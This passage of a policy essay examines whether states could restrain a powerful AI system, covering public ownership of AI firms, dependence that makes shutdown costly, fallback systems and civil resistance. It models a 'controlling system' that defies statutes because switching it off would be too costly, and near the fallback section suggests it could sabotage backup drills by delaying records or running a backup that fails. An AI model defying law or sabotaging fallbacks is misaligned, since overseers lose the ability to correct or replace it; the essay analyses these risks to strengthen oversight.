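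If people can sell their shares, the public may not own the company for long. In 1992 the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, and managers and financiers ended up with much of the stock. Fortune (2024) reported that Matt Bruenig, founder of the think tank People's Policy Project, has proposed a national fund in which every American would hold a share that paid a dividend but could not be sold. This would keep ownership spread out, but citizens who distrusted the fund could not cash out.

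### Alaska without an income tax

Alaska is the nearest American example of a government that ended a tax and paid its citizens. Oil from Prudhoe Bay made the state rich in the late 1970s, and legislators first exempted people from income tax according to how many years they had reported income there. On September 4, 1980, the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that these exemptions violated the state constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which brought the full tax back for everyone. Within three weeks, the Alaska Legislature abolished the tax with *An Act Relating to taxes* (1980), which backdated the repeal to January 1 and provided for refunds. No other state has repealed its personal income tax, according to Davis's *Talking Taxes in Alaska* (2020).

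Voters had already created the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976, through a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income into investments. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. It first planned to pay larger dividends to people who had lived in Alaska longer, but the US Supreme Court struck that down too, so the first dividends, in 1982, were $1,000 for everyone. A statutory formula later set the total at roughly half of the fund's average yearly income, and Alaskans came to treat the dividend as something the state owed them.

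In 2016, after oil prices crashed, the legislature voted about $1.36 billion for dividends under the formula. Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut this to about $696 million. Each person received $1,022, around half of what they had expected. The legislature could have overridden him with a three-quarters majority but did not hold a vote. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the money transferred automatically under the statute.

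The plaintiffs lost in August 2017. Alaska's constitution forbids setting state revenue aside for a special purpose, so that each year's legislature and governor have to choose between competing uses. The 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund, but Winfree (2017), in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, held for the state supreme court that the exception did not cover money coming out. The dividend therefore needs an appropriation and "must compete for annual legislative funding" like any other programme, and the governor could cut it despite a "seemingly mandatory statute". One plaintiff complained that the governor and the legislature could now both ignore the statute (Juneau Empire, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*).

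In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor, Mike Dunleavy, who had promised full Permanent Fund dividends under the state's formula, but legislators kept paying less. In April 2026 the state House considered a dividend of about $3,800, which would have taken nearly $1.5 billion from savings. Three minority Republicans helped vote it down. One of them, Jeremy Bynum, said the state couldn't afford it (KTOO, *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend*, 2026). A leading senator, Bert Stedman, asked whether people wanted a school for their children or large dividend checks. That October most Alaskans received $1,200, including $200 for energy costs. Keithley (2026), who argues against the cuts in *PFD cuts leave money on the table*, calculated that the formula would have given them about $3,900.

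Attempts to bring back a broad tax have failed. In May 2017 the Senate rejected the House's income tax by 15 votes to 4, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Alaska Senate tees up income tax and votes it down* (2017). Walker proposed another personal income tax later that year, but the legislature adjourned without considering it. In January 2026 Dunleavy proposed a sales tax of 4 percent in summer and 2 percent in winter. He also wanted a constitutional amendment to reserve half of the state's annual draw from the fund for dividends, according to KTOO's *Dunleavy introduces sales tax, new dividend formula* (2026). That would have made the dividend a much stronger entitlement. Legislators rejected the plan as unrealistic, KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026) reported.

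Cutting the dividend has in effect replaced the tax. In 2026, a family of four received about $10,800 less than the formula would have paid. That is more than a fifth of a $50,000 income but only about 2 percent of a $500,000 income. An income tax could have raised the same money while taking much less from the poorer family.

Alaska has gone 46 years without an income tax, and its elected politicians still control the budget. They have cut the dividend, even though it goes to every resident and more than 600,000 people notice when it shrinks. Restoring the tax has been much harder. One state is thin evidence, but it suggests that a parliament that abolishes income tax in a good year should not count on restoring it in a bad one.

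Alaska's legislature probably kept its power over the money largely because, as in Nauru, the income goes to the state. Oil companies have tried to influence the legislators. In 2007 Bill Allen, the head of an oil-services firm, admitted bribing several of them while they were deciding on an oil tax. Later that year the legislature raised taxes on oil profits, though it cut them in 2013. The companies could threaten to invest less in Alaska, but they couldn't move the oil fields elsewhere.

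People who lived on an AI company's payments would be much more exposed than Alaskans, who have federal courts above their own and mostly live on wages. Losing two-thirds of a dividend therefore hurts Alaskans but doesn't ruin them.

### The proposals of 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a policy paper it called "intentionally early and exploratory". The fund would give every citizen a stake in the growth of AI. According to the website Corsummit, AI companies would supply part of the starting money, and the fund would also invest in businesses outside the AI industry.

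In July, reports emerged that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of its shares. The company would donate them, so taxpayers would pay nothing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). At that valuation, the stake would be worth $62.5 billion. If a fund held the stake and paid out 5 percent of its value each year, each American would get about $9 a year. Paying each of the 340 million Americans $1,000 a month at the same payout rate would take a fund of roughly $80 trillion, about 65 times OpenAI's valuation.

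The stake would also bring little control. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, its non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors, so an owner of 5 percent of the ordinary shares could not replace them.

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* goes much further. It would make every company with more than $200 million a year in AI sales issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half of the company. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100. The rule would apply separately to each class of share, so founders could not keep control through shares with extra votes. A company that handed over too few shares would owe enough to raise the fund's stake to 60 percent.

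Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and choose its representatives on company boards. The president would nominate them from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. With exactly half the votes, they could block the other shareholders' plans but would need support from some of them to pass their own. The president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. This protection may be weak, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of independent agencies with similar safeguards while their lawsuits continued.

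Sanders estimates the fund's value at about $7 trillion. Newsday reported that an annual payout of 5 percent would give every American just over $1,000 a year, or about $86 a month. The bill only authorises Congress to spend this money, so Congress would have to vote to pay it out, much as legislators do in Alaska. Congress could divide the money between direct payments and services such as health care and housing.

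It is not clear where the cash would come from. A 5 percent payout on $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, and the bill does not require the fund to sell shares to pay it. If the fund kept all its shares, it would rely on dividends from companies that may not be profitable. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was on course for its first profitable quarter, and described a public stake in companies losing tens of billions of dollars a year as a bailout.

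President Trump has shown interest in public ownership but has not committed to a plan. In February 2025 he ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund for what the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) called "great national endeavors". In June 2026 he told reporters that taking small stakes in AI companies "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

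Trump's government had already bought about 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. It received no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. When TIME asked Trump in an interview whether he might also take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In July, a person familiar with Anthropic's position had told Reuters that the company had held no talks with the administration about a stake.

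| | OpenAI's fund | Sanders's bill | Trump's interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who controls the shares | A national fund, with no manager named | Seven federal commissioners | Probably the executive branch |
| Votes | Unsettled | Half the votes in each company | Unsettled; few in practice if it follows the Intel deal |
| Who can stop payments | OpenAI until it hands over shares, then whoever runs the fund | Congress, by not voting the money | Unsettled, since he has set out no payment scheme |
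| Status | A discussion paper and talks | Text published in June 2026; lapses in January 2027 unless passed | Statements of interest |

Roll Call (2026) judged in June that Sanders's bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

### Whether the state would restrain a company it owned

Bernie Sanders's main argument is that the public needs control over AI. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, quotes him as saying that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", and describes voting shares as the means of blocking harmful decisions. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* makes an economic case for broad ownership, arguing that as machines replace labour, wealth will go mostly to whoever owns them.

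Board seats would also give the public information. A regulator often learns about a dangerous model when the company reports it, while a director can ask for the test results before the board approves a release. The commissioners would have to publish how they voted in every company, which would help outsiders notice if they stopped objecting to anything.

Critics answer that a government that owned shares in AI companies would have a reason not to slow them down. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculated that a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial incentive to help the company grow. The publisher Steve Forbes objected that public ownership would blur the line between regulator and participant and encourage political favouritism, according to *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy*.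 The same article quotes Altman as writing that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules". The critics doubt that those representatives would make strict rules for a company whose shares the government held.

A government already has a financial interest in every profitable company because it taxes profits. After the 21 percent federal tax, a 5 percent stake would entitle the government to about 4 cents more of each dollar of profit, which would hardly change its incentives. A 50 percent stake would entitle it to nearly 40 cents more. The critics' argument is therefore fairly weak against OpenAI's offer and much stronger against Sanders's bill, although even a small stake in a single company could tempt officials to favour it over its rivals.

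There is some evidence that governments go easier on publicly owned organisations. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), by the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke environmental laws more often and were less likely to be penalised for it. But the regulators did not usually own these facilities or share in their profits, so the leniency probably had more to do with the political difficulty of punishing another public body. An AI company half-owned by the federal government might be treated as leniently.

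Sanders's bill tries to address the conflict. It requires the fund's board representatives to promote public safety, workers' welfare, fair competition and the environment as well as solvency, and protects them from lawsuits if this costs shareholders money. But it does not address the voters' own interest in the payments. Sanders wrote that if the companies kept growing, the benefits to Americans would "grow along with it" (Fortune, 2026).

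If a safety law lowered the fund's value by a fifth, the annual payment would fall from about $1,000 to $800, and most voters could probably accept the loss. If the fund paid $1,000 a month, the same law would cost each of them $2,400 a year. The larger the payments are compared with people's other income, the more a vote for restraint would cost them, and in an automated economy many people might have little other income.

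A fund that invested widely would reduce this conflict, since an AI law would affect only a small part of its holdings. Norway's oil fund goes further by investing only abroad, so strict regulation of companies at home does not lower its value. But a fund with a small stake in each company has too few votes to control any of them.

Votes don't have to come with a share of the profits, however. When Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government received a "golden share", which pays no dividend but lets the president veto decisions such as closing certain plants. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop sending steel to a mill in Illinois for processing after officials said they would use the veto to block it. A similar share in an AI company would let the government block the release of a model without gaining anything from the company's growth. If it followed the US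 Steel agreement, though, the veto would belong to the president, and Congress would have no say in how he used it.

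## Dependence and the cost of switching the system off

A golden share lets a government forbid a company's decision. If the company goes ahead anyway, the government has to stop it, and that may mean losing the company's services. According to premise 3, fear of this loss could be enough to protect a controlling system.

Germany's gas supply in 2022 shows how heavily people can rely on a supplier they dislike. Russia supplied more than half of Germany's gas imports when it invaded Ukraine that February. Most Germans condemned the invasion, yet Chancellor Olaf Scholz refused to stop buying the gas because he thought an embargo would push Europe into recession. Russia then cut deliveries over the summer and closed its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. Germany bought more gas from Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium, opened its first terminal for liquefied gas in December and got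 through the winter without rationing.

Mild weather and heavy government subsidies helped Germany. Still, the economist Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues had estimated in March 2022 that a sudden stop in Russian energy imports would reduce Germany's output by between 0.5 and 3 percent, and Scholz had dismissed such models. Germany was less dependent than its government believed, but until August the belief had the same effect as real dependence. A supplier gains whenever its customers overestimate how much they need it.

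### Emerson's rule

The sociologist Richard Emerson gave the standard account of this kind of power in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He argued that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants something A controls, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. Whether B likes A makes no difference, so a diabetic who detests the company that supplies their insulin is as dependent on it as one who admires it.

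By the same rule, the country also has power over the AI company, because the company needs its electricity, its customers and its courts to enforce contracts. If each needs the other badly, neither has much advantage. Under premises 4 and 5, the company comes to need almost nothing from the country, while the country keeps needing the company more.

Emerson described four ways in which an unequal relationship can become more equal, and each has a counterpart here:

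- The weaker side can learn to want less. People could give up an AI companion, but not insulin.
- It can find another source, which is what a fallback provides.
- It can give the stronger side something new to want. Emerson had in mind the status that groups grant to their powerful members. Honours and public esteem might work on human directors but probably not on software.
- It can join with others so that the stronger side has nowhere else to go. Several countries could agree to close their markets to a company that defied a court in any one of them.

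### When the threat stops working

An example with invented numbers shows how dependence could protect a system that breaks the law. Suppose that a controlling system supplies a share *d* of a country's essential services, and that a fallback could replace a share *b* of what it supplies. The system disobeys a statute, and parliament can respond by switching it off. Doing so would avoid an expected harm of 5 units, for instance a one-in-ten chance of a harm of 50. The interruption would cost

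20 × *d* × (1 − *b*),

where 20 is the cost of losing every service with nothing to replace it. Parliament acts only if the harm it avoids is greater than this cost.

| Share of services supplied (*d*) | Cost with no fallback | Cost if a fallback replaces half | Cost if a fallback replaces three-quarters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
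| 0.75 | 15 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 5 |

With no fallback, parliament's threat to switch the system off fails once the system supplies more than a quarter of services. If a fallback could replace half of what the system supplies, the threat would work until the system's share of services, *d*, reached 0.5. If the fallback could replace slightly more than three-quarters, the threat would work even if the system supplied every service.

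The threat to switch the system off loses its force before anyone uses it, because the system's directors can make the same calculation as parliament. At *d* = 0.3 with no fallback, carrying out the threat would cause a loss of 6 to avoid a harm of 5. The directors would expect parliament to back down, so they would disobey. Ministers would anticipate this and weaken the bill or never introduce it. Outsiders would see no confrontation, just as in the Apex story, where the president quietly dropped the plan to block the merger. A long period without open defiance could therefore mean either that the law binds the system or that legislators no longer ask it for anything it would refuse.

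Small breaches are even safer for the directors. If switching the system off would avoid a harm of only 1, the threat to do so fails once *d* passes 0.05. Ten such breaches add up to a harm of 10, but a parliament that weighs each one separately will not respond to any of them. To respond, it would have to treat the first breach as a sign of the other nine.

Some of the example's assumptions favour the system. One is that the harm stays at 5 however large the system becomes, although a system that runs most hospitals and police dispatch can do more damage than one that files tax returns. If the harm avoided were 10*d* instead, *d* would cancel out, and Parliament would act whenever a fallback could replace more than half of the services, whatever share the system supplied.

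The example also assumes that the directors know what parliament will do. If they are unsure, and would lose 100 units in a shutdown and gain 5 from a breach, a chance of more than one in twenty that parliament will act is enough to deter them. Legislators do sometimes act out of anger or principle, even when a shutdown would do more harm than good. This protection requires that the directors have something to lose, so it is much stronger against a company that depends on sales than against a system that needs nothing from the country.

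Parliament might also switch off only part of the system. If it can close the payment network and leave the hospitals running, the relevant *d* is the payment network's share. The company could retaliate by stopping the hospitals, or could have built the two services so that neither works alone.

In practice *b* would probably fall as *d* rose, because the people who could do the work by hand would leave or get out of practice. Suppose a system supplies 30 percent of services and a fallback could replace half of them, so that an interruption costs 3. If some years later the system supplies 60 percent and a fallback could replace only a fifth, an interruption costs 9.6.

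There is some evidence that skills fade in this way. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations. A few months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it. The study compared two periods without randomising, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

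### Acting before the harm is clear

If interrupting the system does little harm while *d* is small, a legislature would do best to set limits early. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the technology policy scholar David Collingridge explained why governments tend not to. When a technology is new, society could easily change it but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much else relies on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is now known as the Collingridge dilemma.

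Leaded petrol followed this course. American drivers could buy it from 1923, and a few doctors warned against it almost at once, but they had little evidence about what small amounts of lead did to the public. By the 1970s the evidence was much better, but carmakers and refineries had spent decades designing their products around lead. The United States started to reduce it in that decade and eventually banned it for road vehicles, but not until 1996, and the delay did a great deal of damage.

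Collingridge advised governments to prefer technologies and decisions that they could easily reverse if they proved wrong, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. For a controlling system, this means paying for a fallback while the system still looks harmless. The dilemma may be milder here than it was for lead, because a country can notice that a supplier is irreplaceable even if it can't predict how that supplier will misbehave.

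In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI development. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Barnett examines whether governments that later decided to restrain AI development would still be able to. The paper identifies 15 ways they could lose that ability, such as AI chips spreading too widely to track, and rates how hard each would be to undo.

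The paper rates "societal dependence and public support" as difficult to reverse, the middle of three grades. It rates continued progress in training methods as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget what they have learned, and the political influence of AI companies as reversible, the mildest grade. But according to the paper, dependence and the companies' influence also make each other worse. If so, a government that waited to deal with dependence might find the companies' influence harder to undo than the rating implies.

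These ratings are Barnett's judgements, not measurements. The paper argues that governments should act early because nobody can say in advance where the points of no return are. It also allows that job losses or the misuse of AI could turn the public against further development, which would make restraint easier.

Barnett would make restraint less disruptive by letting existing systems keep running. States would prohibit training runs above a certain size and gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, but hospitals and offices could keep using the models they already had. In the example above, there would be almost no disruption, because nothing would stop working. People would lose only improvements they had not yet received.

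Such a freeze works if the danger lies in the next model. A controlling system that already defies the courts would keep running, with its income and its hold on public services unchanged. The freeze would stop it from getting more capable and might give the country time to build a fallback. Barnett's proposal also assumes that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous. If they were, governments would have to monitor how people used them, even on quite small clusters of chips, which the paper warns may be too difficult.

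### SpaceX, the Pentagon and the suspended models

The US government has recently threatened or ordered three interruptions of this kind, with very different results.

In June 2025, President Trump fell out publicly with Elon Musk and suggested cancelling the federal contracts of Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire its Dragon spacecraft, then the only American vehicle regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts to see which ones they could end, and had concluded that most were vital to the Defense Department and NASA.

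The threat failed because *b* was too low. NASA had tried to avoid depending on one supplier by hiring both SpaceX and Boeing in 2014 to carry astronauts, and it promised Boeing the larger sum. Boeing's Starliner first flew with a crew in June 2024 but developed thruster faults and helium leaks, so NASA brought it back empty. Its two astronauts came home in SpaceX's Dragon the following March. When Trump made his threat three months later, Boeing was still under contract, but the government had no second spacecraft that it trusted.

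SpaceX had not broken any law, and many people would be glad that a president could not ruin a company over a quarrel. Dependence protects a supplier from arbitrary punishment as well as from lawful orders. Musk's quick retreat also fits Emerson's rule, since SpaceX needed the government's money.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 had a more mixed result. Claude was the first frontier AI model on the US military's classified networks, but Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement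 with the Pentagon the same day.

The government could drop Anthropic because rivals were willing to take its place. But it gave the Pentagon up to six months to finish the change, which suggests officials thought a safe replacement could take that long. The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces used Claude in strikes on Iran within hours of Trump's order. Anthropic sued rather than give in. In March a federal judge in California blocked the measures as probable retaliation for the company's public statements. In April an appeals court in Washington let a separate version of the supply-chain designation stand while that case continued.

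The Pentagon failed to make a supplier accept its terms, although it could begin to replace it. The roles also differed from those in the threat model, because the company insisted on limits and the state wanted to remove them. The clearest restraint in the dispute was the one the California ruling placed on the government.

In June 2026, a US government directive led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and barred all foreign nationals from using the models, even those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for every customer and announced this by the end of the night, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

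Anthropic complied but objected, calling the order a misunderstanding and saying that the same standard, applied to the whole industry, would essentially halt new releases, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions on June 30, after 18 days. By then the company had agreed to security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* explains.

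Restraint worked here, but under very easy conditions. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public only three days before the order, so hardly anyone relied on it yet. The company's older models and its competitors' models stayed online. In the terms of the example, *d* was close to 0 and *b* was close to 1. An order to suspend every Claude model after years of use in hospitals and tax offices would have been a much harder test.

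The order also came from the executive branch alone, without Congress or a court. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not publish it. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) points out that informal negotiations ended it within weeks. It cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. An executive that can stop a company by letter can also lift the order the same way, or favour the company in return for something else.

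### The outages of November 2026

An outage interrupts a service without any dispute over who controls it, so it gives some idea of the disruption that switching a system off would cause. AI services had several outages in November 2026. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT Down?* reported that problems with logins and several ChatGPT features lasted about ten hours on November 11. Two days later, Claude had two failures that lasted about four and a half hours in total, based on the times in Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day*. ChatGPT had more problems on November 25, when business and education customers were among those affected, according to UNN's *ChatGPT has experienced a major outage* (2026), and again on November 30.

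Office workers and programmers lost time, but these failures caused no national emergency. Many tasks could wait until the evening, and many users could switch to a rival. The outages were also short. Notebookcheck calculated from the companies' own figures that ChatGPT was unavailable for just under eight hours in total over the 90 days to early September, and Claude for about thirteen. A government trying to force a company to obey would have to do without its system until the company gave in, which could take weeks. People cannot wait a month for medicines, wages and food deliveries, even if they can wait a day.

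The outages that did frighten people that month were failures of ordinary technology. On Friday, November 13, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped all departures in the United States for about four and a half hours, the longest halt since September 11, 2001, according to Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026). Excessive data traffic had overwhelmed old telecommunications equipment. IBTimes UK's *From FAA Flight Halts to NSA Net* (2026) reported that airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, though not all because of the halt.

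The aviation failure lasted less than half as long as ChatGPT's trouble two days earlier but did far more damage, which is a reason to be careful with *d*. A system that supplies 2 percent of a country's services could be impossible to switch off if that 2 percent is air traffic control. An estimate of the country's dependence based on an AI company's number of users, or its share of government spending, could be badly wrong.

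AI was indirectly involved in at least one of that week's failures. The National Security Agency's classified network went down on November 17. Cyprus Mail quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributing the outage to patches for a software flaw that someone had discovered using AI. Clayton said systems were not coming back as expected after their upgrades, and handoffs between systems were also failing.

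*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control because AI disrupts their lives, even if no AI gains any control. A parliament that deliberately switches off a controlling system may cause the same kind of loss, because citizens who depend on the system may be unable to get paid or see a doctor, even though the parliament has regained power over it.

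### More than one supplier

A government depends less on any one AI supplier if it buys from several, because it can then drop any of them. This helped the Pentagon in February, but it would have helped less on September 3, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the chatbot of Musk's SpaceXAI, all failed within a few hours of one another. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure problem and SpaceXAI an outage at its computing centre in Memphis.

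ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on 3 September, possibly by coincidence. However, Anthropic rents computing power from its competitor SpaceXAI, which apologised that day to the partners who use its computers. Dir.bg's *Защо ChatGPT, Claude и Grok спряха едновременно на 3 септември* notes that the Memphis outage could explain the trouble at Anthropic and SpaceXAI, but not at OpenAI. If the outage did cause both failures, a business that kept Grok as its backup for Claude had no backup that morning.

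OpenAI and Anthropic also share weak points in the outside services they rely on. A Microsoft failure on November 12 disrupted both companies' connections to Microsoft's email and office software, according to CNA's *Microsoft 365, Outlook down for thousands of US users, Downdetector shows*. In July, a maintenance failure at an infrastructure provider disrupted ChatGPT for hours, and the provider's automatic defences against attack then caused a second wave of disruption, according to OpenAI (2026). A government that wanted independent suppliers would have to check who owns the data centres, chips and networks each one relies on.

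Having several suppliers also helps only if each has room for the others' customers. Suppose that three companies each supply a third of a country's AI services and run their computers at 90 percent of capacity. If the government suspends one, the other two have only enough spare capacity to replace about 22 percent of its services. To replace all of them, each company would have to run at no more than two-thirds of capacity all year. Few companies would leave a third of such expensive equipment idle unless someone paid or forced them to.

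During Microsoft's outage, engineers moved traffic away from the failed servers, but the working servers had too little spare capacity and were overwhelmed, according to *Friday the 13th delivers tech horror show* (Mawson, 2026). The disruption lasted more than twelve hours. Electricity grid operators guard against this kind of failure by keeping enough capacity in reserve to survive the sudden loss of any single large plant or line. A regulator could require AI suppliers to hospitals and payment networks to keep similar reserves.

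Rival suppliers might also jointly refuse to obey a safety law, since companies that compete for customers can still share an interest in defeating it. If all of them refuse, *b* drops to whatever the state can provide itself. OpenAI's readiness to replace Anthropic at the Pentagon suggests that a joint refusal would be hard to maintain while there is business to win. Two companies would find it easier than ten.

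However, concentration also helps a government that wants to restrain AI development. Barnett recommends keeping chip production among a few companies and steering small buyers towards renting from large data centres, so that governments can find and monitor the chips. This would tend to make a country more dependent on a few large providers. The country could partly reduce this dependence by having a small number of well-monitored sites with several unrelated owners, one of them public.

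### Fallbacks that work when needed

A second contract provides a fallback only once the supplier has a working system, as NASA found with Starliner. When the NSA's network failed, by contrast, the agency still had other secure systems that their users knew how to operate. Officials told CNN that these could carry urgent intelligence to the president, IBTimes UK reported. They could not do everything the main network did, but a fallback that handles only urgent work is often enough. A country that has switched off its AI needs to keep paying pensions and treating emergencies, but it can put up with slow planning permission for a while.

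The software for a fallback might be fairly cheap to keep. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or more chips can run on a cluster of only a few, and that the best openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett raises this as a danger because it makes a harmful model very hard to contain, but it also means a government could store a good older model of its own. Serving a whole country would still take many chips, and the model would be of little use without up-to-date patient records, payment details and staff who knew how to connect it to them.

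US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want a law requiring the biggest AI companies to be able to shut down their strongest models at all times, according to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026). An expert report for California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposes making companies prove that they can shut their models down and letting the state order a dangerous model shut down. These proposals would settle whether a government can stop a model, but they would not reduce the disruption caused by stopping it. A country with no fallback might therefore never dare to use its off switch, however well it works.

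Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to prepare and test plans for leaving any technology company that supports their critical functions. A similar law for public services could require each hospital or pension office to run without its main AI system for a day every few months. The first drills would probably go badly and cost money, but they would give parliament a measured value of *b* instead of a guess. They would also keep staff practised at working without the system. In late 2026, several of the organisations that suffered outages were cutting jobs. There was no evidence that the cuts had caused the failures, but Cyprus Mail quotes Liz Fong-Jones, a specialist in software resilience, as saying that a system's resilience comes partly from people with experience of it.

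A controlling system would have good reason to make such drills fail. It could hand over records late or in a format nobody else can read. It could also offer to run the backup itself at no charge, but a backup whose code it writes and maintains might stop working on the day parliament needs it. The people who build the backup would therefore need their own budget and copies of the data, and would have to work without the system's help.

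## Popular opposition when labour and soldiers are no longer needed

If a parliament is afraid to switch off a controlling AI system, the public might still try to stop it by refusing to cooperate. People have brought down governments this way when courts and legislatures could do nothing. According to premise 5, refusal would no longer work, because the system would not need people to work or fight for it.

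### Why rulers need cooperation

Around 1550 the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked in *Anti-Dictator* (the title of a 1942 translation) why whole nations obey one man who has only two eyes and two hands. He pointed out that the tyrant has to recruit his spies and enforcers from the people themselves, and he advised them, "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed."

La Boétie also explained why people seldom take this advice. Five or six men close to the tyrant profit from his rule, six hundred profit under them and six thousand under those, until millions have something to lose. Tyrants also win over the crowd with wheat and wine. La Boétie thought the people who cheered were fools, since the ruler was only returning part of what he had taken from them. That objection does not apply to a controlling AI system that pays people out of what its own machines produce.

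The American political scientist Gene Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, turned the idea into a theory. He lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, the number of people who help, their skills, the habits and beliefs that make people obey, material resources, and the means to punish. All six depend on cooperation, so people can cut them off by refusing together to cooperate. Sharp adds that the more closely a ruler controls people, the more help the ruler needs. AI could change that by letting a few people watch and administer a country more closely than thousands of officials do now.

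Sharp never claimed that refusal always works. Its effect depends partly on how much the rulers need the people who refuse.

People can oppose those in power by refusing to work, serve as soldiers, carry out orders as officials, buy their products or vote for them. A failed coup in Germany shows how much power workers and officials once had. On March 13, 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, chancellor. The army refused to fire on the rebels, so the elected government fled. Workers then began a general strike that stopped the trams and cut off much of the city's water, gas and electricity. Senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. Kapp gave up power on March 17.

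Kapp controlled the streets but could not get anyone to run the country for him. If software had operated the power stations and the central bank's payments, and had carried out his orders, he might have stayed in power much longer.

### The record of civil resistance

Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to remove a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence. It found that nonviolent campaigns were more than twice as effective as violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth's 2008 article of the same title reported that 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns had succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

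The article estimates that defections by soldiers and police more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success. E-International Relations' review of the book *Why Civil Resistance Works* puts the increase in probability at 60 percent. The figures are compatible if the first refers to odds. If a campaign's odds rose from even to 4 to 1, its probability of success would rise from 50 percent to 80 percent, a relative increase of 60 percent.

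Causation is harder to establish, since soldiers may abandon a government because they see it is already losing. Stephan and Chenoweth also expected nonviolent campaigns to produce more defections than violent ones, but found no significant difference. They acknowledge that their data probably leave out campaigns that governments crushed at the start, which would make resistance look more successful than it was.

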